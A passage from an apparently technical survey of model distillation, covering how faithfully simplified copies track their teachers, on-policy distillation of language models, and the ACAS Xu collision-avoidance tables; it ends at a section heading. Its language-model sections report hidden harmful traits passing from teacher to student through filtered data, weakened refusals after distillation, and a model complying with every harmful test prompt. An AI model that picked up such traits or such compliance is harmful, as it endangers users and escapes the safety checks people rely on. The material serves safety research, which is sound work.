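They also compared the written reasoning of student and teacher using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, and found no significant correlation between that score and performance. A measure based on similarity of meaning ranked the responses in almost the same order. Both measures could give a high score to a student that repeats the teacher's argument with one wrong number, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

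Agreement can be high even when the copy has lost most of what made the teacher worth training. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. This linear copy accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the network's output. The three models accounted for the following shares of the variation in actual costs:

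| Model | Share of variation in actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear copy of the network | 0.67 |

The network outperforms the ordinary linear model by 0.09, and the copy misses 0.08 of the variation in the network's output. That missing variation can include nearly everything the network learned that a linear model could not express.

It is not surprising that the copy came last, because the linear model fitted to a dataset by least squares has the lowest squared error any linear model can have on that dataset, so a linear copy can at best tie with it there. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If both linear models were least-squares fits on the data used for scoring, the figures would imply that adding a linear correction to the network removes about 85 per cent of its squared error and raises its score to 0.98. Ordinary training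 should already have found such a correction. Much of the gap may therefore come from how Eshbaugh trained or tested these particular models, and engineers should not expect a loss of this size in general. Any team that distils a network into a simple model can easily check for a loss by fitting the same kind of model to the original data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues changed the inputs in a controlled way. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets. The brackets came in 20 types, and every closing bracket had to match the most recent one still open. After "([", for instance, the next closing bracket must be "]". The training sequences were nested up to ten levels deep.

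The first test set kept the patterns of opening and closing from the training data but changed the bracket types, so that "([])[]" might become "{()}[]". The second used patterns that never occurred in training, and the third used deeper nesting. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets.

The network has two layers of attention. The first works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to find the bracket that needs closing. To do so, the second layer computes a vector for the current position, called a query, and one for each candidate position, called a key. It draws most heavily on the positions whose keys best fit the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways:

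- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most over 1,000 training sequences.
- They grouped the keys and queries from the same sequences into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the layer draw only on the best-fitting position and ignore the rest, a change that requires no data.

The simplified models are versions of the network with only this layer edited. They are much closer to the original than a decision tree would be, but they still diverged from it.

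| | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original | Perfect | Nearly perfect | About 75% |
| Agreement when four directions remain | Nearly 100% | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
| Agreement when only the best position counts | High | High | Lower |

Clustering and reducing the number of directions both produced simplified models that generalised worse than the original. With eight directions, for example, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The third simplification was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. Someone who studied only a simplified model could therefore have underestimated or overestimated how well the original generalised, depending on the method.

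According to the researchers, this is because the reduced vectors keep coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for familiar sequences, but the original also relies on finer distinctions when it generalises. These distinctions account for little of the variation in the training sample, so a method that keeps the largest variation discards them. Tree fitting carries a similar risk, because a distinction that matters in few recorded states barely reduces the training error.

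*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, applies the same caution to safety checks. If researchers look for a mechanism of deception in a simplified stand-in and find none, they have learned only that they did not find one in the stand-in.

A second experiment used somewhat larger transformers that predict the next character in Java programs. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention component at a time and measured agreement only where the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name used earlier in the program. In those cases, simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages.

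Deeper nesting had caused trouble with the artificial brackets but made no visible difference in Java. The researchers suggest that real code contains other clues to the right bracket. An engineer therefore can't reliably predict whether the copy will diverge on an input from how unfamiliar the input looks. These models were small, and simplifying several components together might have caused larger differences.

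### Predicting agreement on new inputs

Small changes to an input can also make a copy behave differently from its teacher. Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, studied compressed networks that detect security flaws and duplicated code. The copies performed about as well as their teachers on ordinary programs. The researchers then renamed variables and made other edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The copies' performance fell by up to 285 per cent more than the teachers', so where a teacher lost 10 points, a copy could lose 38.5. The edits were chosen to mislead the models, so this figure describes a bad case rather than ordinary use.

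Lower agreement does not always mean a greater loss. Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict Californian house prices, on data from only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, and again fitted a linear copy to the network.

| Income range | Agreement (share of the network's variation) | Network's error | Copy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% (familiar) | About 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
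| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Agreement fell sharply at the lowest incomes, yet the copy lost less accuracy there than in the familiar range. At the highest incomes, agreement held steady, but the teacher became so inaccurate that the copy outperformed it. An engineer who tracked only agreement would have missed the more serious problem, the teacher's inaccuracy.

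In some settings, agreement falls predictably on unfamiliar inputs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of independently trained image classifiers on familiar photographs and on altered or newly collected ones. For six of the eight changes they highlight, agreement on the familiar photographs predicted agreement on the unfamiliar ones almost perfectly, following a straight line on a suitable scale. By their fitted lines, two networks that agree on 95 per cent of ordinary photographs would agree on about 88 per cent when artificial fog is added and 84 per cent when artificial snow is added.

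The relationship was weak for images of cancer tissue and for photographs from wildlife cameras. Baek and colleagues also did not study pairs in which one model was distilled from the other, and they found the full pattern, in which agreement and accuracy follow the same line, only in neural networks. Their results therefore give no basis for predicting how often a tree will agree with the network it came from.

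An engineer can measure agreement under new conditions directly by running both models on unlabelled recordings, since counting agreement requires no correct answers. People then need to judge only the cases where the two models differ, plus a sample of the rest to catch shared mistakes. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) proposes that developers publish such results with every distilled model. They would list the teacher's abilities that matter for the intended use, the difficult inputs used to test each one, and the losses they accepted.

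### From single predictions to runs

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers fixed the inputs in advance, so errors could not compound as they can when a controller runs. Even the bracket models predicted each closing bracket from a correct sequence, whatever mistakes they had made earlier. The reasoning students are a partial exception because they build on their own earlier steps, but the agreement figures cover only their final answers.

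An agreement rate that looks high for a classifier is low for a controller, because a controller makes many decisions in each run. If a copy agrees with its teacher in 99 per cent of states and its disagreements are independent, it would complete only 13 per cent of 200-step runs without a disagreement. At 95 per cent agreement, it would complete fewer than one in 25,000. Bounds based on the chance that the copy ever departs from the teacher are therefore almost useless at these rates.

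Many of those departures may be harmless, as they were for the copy that always goes right in the corridor. Tests on classifiers cannot show whether a departure is harmless, because they count every wrong answer equally and don't measure what happens afterward. With a simulator, an engineer can estimate how much each disagreement worsens the outcome by trying an action and letting the teacher finish the run, as AggreVaTe does.

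## Language models: distilled students and extracted programs

Nobody has proved that a distilled language model behaves well in general. As of 2026, the guarantees for language models cover small parts of small models such as GPT-2, and "behaves well" has no precise specification that a verifier could check. Distillation also leaves the student far too large for an exact verifier. The smallest student that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 has 1.5 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. When people call a distilled language model easier to check, they mean that it is smaller, better tested or easier to inspect.

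The case for deploying such a student therefore rests on tests, which must cover what the student picked up from its teacher and what it lost. A second approach still aims for proof. A capable AI finds a solution, and engineers deploy only a program they can check.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A student trained only on its teacher's texts therefore has the weakness of behaviour cloning. *On-policy distillation* is the counterpart of DAgger for language models, and *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) cites the original DAgger paper for the problem it addresses. Each round has four steps:

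1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same preceding text.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
4. The updated student writes the next batch.

DAgger collects the teacher's own actions and keeps all the old data, whereas here the teacher usually only scores the token that the student chose, and each update uses recent answers. Scoring a finished text takes much less computation than writing one. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) measured a training run in which the teacher's processors averaged 9.8 per cent utilisation and spent most of the time waiting for the student.

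Let x be the prompt, y_i the i-th token of the answer and y_{<i} the text before it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, write the quantity that training minimises as

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = E_{y∼π_S} Σ_i [ln π_S(y_i | x, y_{<i}) − ln π_T(y_i | x, y_{<i})],

where π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities and the average is over answers that the student writes. This is the *reverse* Kullback–Leibler divergence. The student comes first in it, whereas the teacher came first in the divergence of the previous section. Each token then receives the score

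A_i = ln(π_T(y_i | x, y_{<i}) / π_S(y_i | x, y_{<i})).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the score is +0.47 when the teacher gives it 0.8 and −1.61 when the teacher gives it 0.1.

The order of the two models in the divergence affects what the student learns. Suppose the teacher adds a warning to half of its answers and the student never does. The forward divergence is infinite, because the student never produces answers that the teacher often produces. The reverse divergence can be as low as ln 2, or 0.69. On-policy distillation that uses the reverse divergence therefore puts only a limited penalty on dropping part of the teacher's behaviour.

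### Teachers that misjudge the student's text

The teacher has to score the student's text, which it would not have written itself. *O²PD* (2026) tested a teacher with 4 billion parameters that solved 85.8 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, and a student that solved 73.8 per cent. When the teacher had to finish the student's partial solutions, its accuracy fell, and it fell further the more the student had written. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher stayed accurate wherever it took over an attempt that the student got right. Its accuracy declined only on attempts that the student went on to get wrong, so its guidance is worst on the attempts that most need correcting.

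Ding and Zhang checked whether the teacher's scores had the right sign. They took 500 mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong student answer, and looked at the teacher's scores for the tokens of the final answer. A score is misleading if it is negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave misleading scores 30.6 per cent of the time, and a 235-billion-parameter teacher did so 50.6 per cent of the time. The larger teacher gave negative scores to 97.8 per cent of the right answers and 96.6 per cent of the wrong ones.

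These percentages overstate the problem somewhat. The average score over the tokens a student might write equals minus the divergence between student and teacher, so it is negative whenever the two differ. Training depends on how tokens score relative to each other, so a correct answer with a mildly negative score may still become more likely. But the signs of the largest teacher's scores carried almost no information about which answers were right.

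The students improved anyway, and those trained only on answers with misleading scores did about as well as those trained on everything. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens that the student had considered least likely, which worked about as well as distillation. Much of the gain in this experiment evidently came from the student avoiding its own unlikely tokens rather than from imitating the teacher.

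*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result with other models. Distillation raised one student's accuracy on competition mathematics from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent, close to the teacher's 39.3. The student became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the researchers found no problem that the distilled student could solve and the original student could not, given up to 1,024 attempts.

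With another pair of models, the same method produced a student that filled nearly every answer to the length limit:

| | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Before training began, the teacher already gave its best scores to the student's overlong, repetitive answers, although it almost never writes such text itself. This is probably because repetition is easy to predict, so each repeated token gets a high probability. Tests of the teacher's own answers could not have revealed this fault. Leaving out the answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by about 3 points.

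Other remedies check the teacher before using its scores. *Verify Before You Distill* reports that the teacher's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. On problems that the teacher usually fails, its most confident answer was wrong 84 per cent of the time for code and 61 per cent for mathematics. The paper's method has the teacher attempt each problem three times and uses its scores only if at least two attempts succeed. Otherwise the student learns from an automatic check of its own answers. This raised the average score over seven benchmarks by 2.1 points for a small student and 1.1 for a larger one. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the correlation between the teacher's scores and the results of the check for each prompt. It strengthens the teacher's influence when the correlation is positive and weakens or reverses it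 when the correlation is negative. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher to finish the student's partial solutions before distillation begins.

All three methods need a reliable way to mark answers right or wrong, which usually exists for mathematics and code but not for honesty or good judgement about harm. In those areas, a teacher's errors in judging its student's text are much harder to detect.

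### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can acquire behaviour that nobody can find in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training. Students can also pick up harmful tendencies from a teacher's numbers or code.

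Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. A short calculation suggests why. Let both start from parameters θ₀, and let a small change d turn the starting model into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, for some small η > 0. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

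d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

Imitating the teacher on any input, even strings of numbers, moves the student partly in the teacher's direction and never against it. If d made the teacher favour cats, the student's step tends to make it favour cats too. d has no such meaning for a student that started from a different model. Real training takes many steps, and they are not small, so the calculation explains the tendency but does not predict its size.

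In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much the shared start matters. They used small models whose developers had varied the initial parameters and the order of the training data separately. They trained each student on numbers from a biased teacher, and a control on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Student compared with teacher | Runs with a preference above every control | Median increase in those runs |
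|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The student and teacher don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is far weaker when they don't. Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same numbers did so in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models. Skills can also transfer this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions gained 32.5 percentage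 points at counting letters, while a student with a different base model gained nothing.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a much smaller model when they trained all its parameters, so the adapter cannot be the whole explanation. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13 per cent with no system prompt. This fragility makes the trait less likely to appear in use, but also means that a test with the wrong prompt is likely to miss it.

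The transfer also happens in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own answers and the student never trains on the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful advice and had them supervise students on harmless prompts. Students trained on-policy became more harmful than students trained on the teacher's answers. Filtering the text cannot stop this, because the trait passes through the scores.

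Nor does a different starting model give full protection when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a Qwen teacher with 32 billion parameters. In workplace scenarios where reaching a goal puts people at risk, one version avoided the harm 24.9 per cent of the time and the other 56.3 per cent. Both then answered the same science questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Students from other base models still took on much of the difference:

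| Student | Harm avoided, after the harm-accepting teacher | Harm avoided, after the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The two teachers would have made different choices on only about 2 per cent of the tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training narrowed Granite's gap from 23.5 points to 9.5 and Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. The effect was weaker with a pair of Mistral teachers, and the Granite students hardly differed, so the strength of the transfer depends on the pairing. Standard tests of whether the students refuse harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the two teachers' students. An engineer relying on those tests would have missed a near doubling in how often the student avoided harm in the scenarios.

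### Distillation after unlearning

Training a copy from random initial parameters can also remove unwanted skills. Developers sometimes try to make a model *unlearn* a dangerous skill through further training, but the skill usually returns after a little retraining on relevant examples. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a fresh copy trained to imitate the model after unlearning resists such retraining much better.

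Researchers first trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean. They also trained an ideal comparison model on English alone, then taught two students to reproduce its outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random parameters. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the comparison model. Yet when the researchers retrained them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the comparison model did, a large difference that the students' outputs had not revealed before retraining.

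In practice nobody has the ideal model, so Lee and colleagues applied existing unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. The student kept the desired skills and resisted relearning the unwanted ones. They got similar results when removing multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

Training from random parameters is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, only partly damages the unlearned model before repairing it by distillation:

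θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN.

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (a fresh start). A larger α gave more resistance to relearning but needed more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. On a more realistic test of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, it also slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by almost 5 points. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data for the repair.

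These results fit the findings on inherited traits. In both cases, a student that shares its teacher's starting point inherits more than is visible in the teacher's outputs. However, most distilled language models start from another pretrained model and may already have the unwanted skill from that pretraining.

### Refusals after distillation

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, and distillation can change how reliably a student refuses them. Measuring this change requires care because the student can be compared with either its teacher or its starting model. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that DeepSeek-R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts in their test. A student that copied R1 perfectly would also comply with all 50.

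Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared six students of R1 with their starting models. On multiple-choice questions about risky content, four students did worse than their starting models and two did better, with changes ranging from a loss of 9.8 points to a gain of 7.3. On risky questions that a model should decline, the average refusal rate fell from 60.7 to 59.4 per cent, while the average share of harmful answers fell from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent. One small mathematics model accounts for more than half of the drop in harmful answers, and two larger models that had given none began to give a few. These results are more mixed than the overall decline in safety that the researchers describe.

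Choosing a safer source of training data has limited benefit. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students still produced harmful answers after training only on safe responses from R1. The written reasoning behind those responses was often risky, and some of it noted the danger but still elaborated on the harmful request. Removing every example with risky reasoning would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data. A more capable teacher does not reliably produce a safer student either, according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). In the *DART* (2026) experiments, the student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

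Distilled models may also refuse differently. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), whether an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 refused depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed gradually. The paper suggests that a student may learn to imitate deliberation without using it to decide, though the two models differ in many other ways.

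Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models on everyday instructions. On one test, the success rate of harmful requests against a Llama student rose from 12 to 40 per cent. Ordinary training on the same data, without a teacher, raised it to only 23 per cent, so the teacher's signal seems to have weakened refusals further. On another test, the rate for a Gemma student rose from 16 to 51 per cent, but ordinary training raised it to 53, which suggests that the further training itself was responsible. When the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in the training text, the rate for the distilled Gemma student was only 19 per cent. Because the effects are so sensitive to formatting, engineers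 have to repeat the refusal tests on the finished student, in the format that its users will see.

### Deploying a program that an AI found

A program can be short enough to read and precise enough to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to use powerful AI for finding solutions and to run only code that comes with a proof. They divide the work into four steps:

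1. Discover the algorithm or knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Neural networks already do the first step better than people for many tasks. People, with AI assistance, would keep control of the second. AI would do the third and fourth, producing *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof of its compliance. Secure hardware would check the proof and block any program without one. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems of this kind will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

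The scheme is appealing because nobody has to trust the AI. A small program can check a proof mechanically, even though finding one can take great ingenuity, and a dishonest AI cannot make a false theorem pass a correct check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of such schemes. Each combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a certificate people can audit. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

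Turning a trained network into a program is the hardest step to automate. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a system called MIPS that does this for small recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly, simplifies its parameters, and then looks for clusters among the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers so that it can describe the network with lookup tables. It then finds short formulas for the tables and writes them as a Python program.

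MIPS produced programs with perfect accuracy on test cases for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Current models write far better code, so the comparison is dated, but the method still shows that a program can come from the network itself rather than from human examples of code. Michaud and colleagues did not prove the programs correct, although programs this short are good candidates for proof.

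The method also depends on the tasks being small. All 62 involve lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers, and the researchers left out any task that their networks had not learned perfectly. MIPS labels clusters with bits by trying every assignment. Two bits allow 24 assignments and three allow 40,320, but four allow about 2 × 10¹³.

### Scheduling code at Google

Google has deployed at very large scale a program that AI found without extracting it from a network. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its tasks was to find a program that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each incoming job. A machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, or if its processors are fully used while much of its memory is free.

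Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The program that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine the score

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and a higher score is better. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only when c = m. So among machines with the same c + m, the formula always ranks highest the one on which the job would use up processors and memory in equal proportion. A job that takes half of each gets −3, and one that takes 90 per cent of the processors and 10 per cent of the memory gets about −10. Proving such a property of a neural network would take a solver, and here it takes a line of algebra.

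Google DeepMind reported that the formula recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It said it preferred code to a policy from deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google therefore gained simplicity without losing performance, as in the cases where a small tree outperformed its teacher.

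The surrounding system also contributes to safety, because the formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. A poor ranking can waste capacity but cannot put a job on a machine without room for it. The 0.7 per cent figure is a measurement, and no proof about the formula could establish it, because it depends on the jobs that Google's customers and staff submit.

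### What a proof leaves open

Many valuable tasks have no known short program. A translator or an image classifier relies on a vast number of small regularities, and a program that reproduced them all might be as hard to verify as the original network. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will eventually convert such knowledge into code, but the available evidence comes from tasks like binary addition and job scheduling, which need only a few lines of code.

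Proofs about physical effects also need a model of the environment. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes. A proof is more likely to fail because the model omits something ordinary, like friction in the cart example. Proofs about software alone avoid much of this difficulty, which may be why Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with computer security. But hardware can fail, and attackers look for behaviour that a model of the hardware omits.

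Writing the specification is harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials, but a system that meets this specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password. Nobody has a formal statement of a requirement such as "do not harm people" that covers the cases people care about, and Tegmark and Omohundro propose working on easier problems first.

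In 2023 they named writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps. The verified operating system kernel seL4 had taken enormous effort to produce. By 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems, so proving is becoming a much smaller obstacle. This helps with simple copies too, because an engineer can ask for a proof of a property that would once have taken months of expert work.

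Even when proofs are easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could supply a flawless proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the items of the input. This omission is easy to spot, but a similar one in the specification for a power grid or a hospital may not be, and a proof checker would not detect it.

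Engineers can use some of the saved labour to check the specification. They can write down plainly unacceptable programs, such as the one that returns an empty list, and ask the AI to prove that the specification excludes each one. A failed attempt would point to a gap before anyone relies on the finished program, but somebody still has to think of the unacceptable programs.

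## A case from aviation: one collision-avoidance policy copied in several ways

ACAS Xu helps drones avoid mid-air collisions. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to replace the one now mandatory on large passenger aircraft. Researchers have copied its policy into neural networks, decision trees and other forms, and have examined some of these copies in great detail.

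The teacher is a lookup table, and its best-known copy is a set of neural networks. The developers made this copy to save memory, and it is harder to verify than the table, so the case can't show how much easier a simple copy is to verify. But whichever model is simpler, a copy can fail where its teacher succeeds, and some runs can be dangerous even when the average results are good.

### The score table

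Once a second, ACAS Xu compares the drone it protects, called the ownship, with another aircraft, the intruder. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list its seven inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's
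- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude
- the previous advisory

The system then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second. The advisories are meant to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

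The table covers 120 million combinations of input values and gives each of the five advisories a score in each combination, which makes 600 million numbers. The developers calculated the scores by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule for two simplified public versions of the system. The score of advisory a in state s is

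Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′),

where P is the probability of each possible next state and γ is a discount. The immediate reward R penalises near mid-air collisions, but also unnecessary alerts and reversals of direction. The table therefore balances safety against nuisance, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that it avoids every collision it could.

The system needs the scores as well as the best advisory because its sensors are imprecise. It represents its uncertainty as several possible states sᵢ with weights bᵢ, and issues the advisory with the highest value of

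Σᵢ bᵢ · Q(sᵢ, a).

Suppose the intruder is probably far away (weight 0.6) but may be close (weight 0.4). If it is far away, "clear of conflict" scores 0 and a left turn scores −1. If it is close, they score −100 and −5. A weighted vote between the best advisory for each state would choose "clear of conflict", but the weighted average scores are −40 and −2.6, so the system chooses the left turn. The system also uses the scores to combine the threats from several intruders.

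Dynamic programming originally produced a table of scores that took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers made it 180 times smaller by removing states where the scores vary little, but it still takes more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimate that a version for older certified aircraft computers should take less than 120 megabytes. Newer computers have enough memory, but certifying them is slow and expensive.

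### A thousandfold compression

Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table's scores. The network takes up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

A network trained to minimise squared error gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory. The best two advisories in a state often have similar scores, so a small error can reverse their order. When the table's advisory was a turn, the network's advisory matched it only 72 to 74 per cent of the time.

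The researchers therefore used an *asymmetric loss*, which penalises errors more heavily if they could change the choice. Julian and Kochenderfer give the formula they used for the simplified versions. Let e be the network's score minus the table's, and let N be the number of advisories. The penalty is

- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) for underestimating the best advisory
- c(e² + |e|) for overestimating any other advisory
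- e² for an error in the harmless direction.

They set c = 40, so with five advisories an error of one point gives a loss of 320, 80 or 1. In the 2018 experiment, an asymmetric loss of this kind raised agreement on turns to between 90 and 94 per cent. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of all states.

Decision trees did much worse. Even at sizes up to 100 megabytes, they chose a different advisory in more than 6 per cent of states, and their typical error in the scores was over three times the network's. This is probably because the right advisory depends on combinations of distance, angle and speed, which single-input tests represent poorly. The trees also had to store five scores in every leaf. For this table, a decision tree would have been easier to verify than the network, but larger and less accurate.

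### Average safety in simulation

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the network's probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000, compared with 1.55 in 10,000 for the table. The network also issued fewer alerts and reversed direction less often. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's scores changing gradually between states, whereas the table uses the nearest stored state.

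However, the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one network has to run for each state, so the copy was slightly faster than the table. The researchers compared successive versions with an updated table in 10 million encounters.

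| Version | Near mid-air collisions per million encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.35% |
| After also changing the target advisories | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The first version had 25 per cent more near mid-air collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that the table applies to "clear of conflict" while the aircraft are still on course to pass close to each other. The penalty creates a sudden jump in the scores, which a small network represents poorly, and trying to fit the jump also made the network less accurate elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the network's output.

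The asymmetric loss had caused another problem by widening the gap between the best advisory's score and the others. During flight, the system adjusts the scores slightly, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early, but adjustments that changed the table's choice no longer changed the network's. Julian and colleagues fixed this by training the networks to favour the advisory that the table would choose after the adjustments.

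The final networks had slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, but the difference was only about 21 in 10 million encounters and could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the two performed about equally well on average. The average also depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs in the simulation, so a fault in handling a rare kind barely affects it.

### Searching backward from a collision

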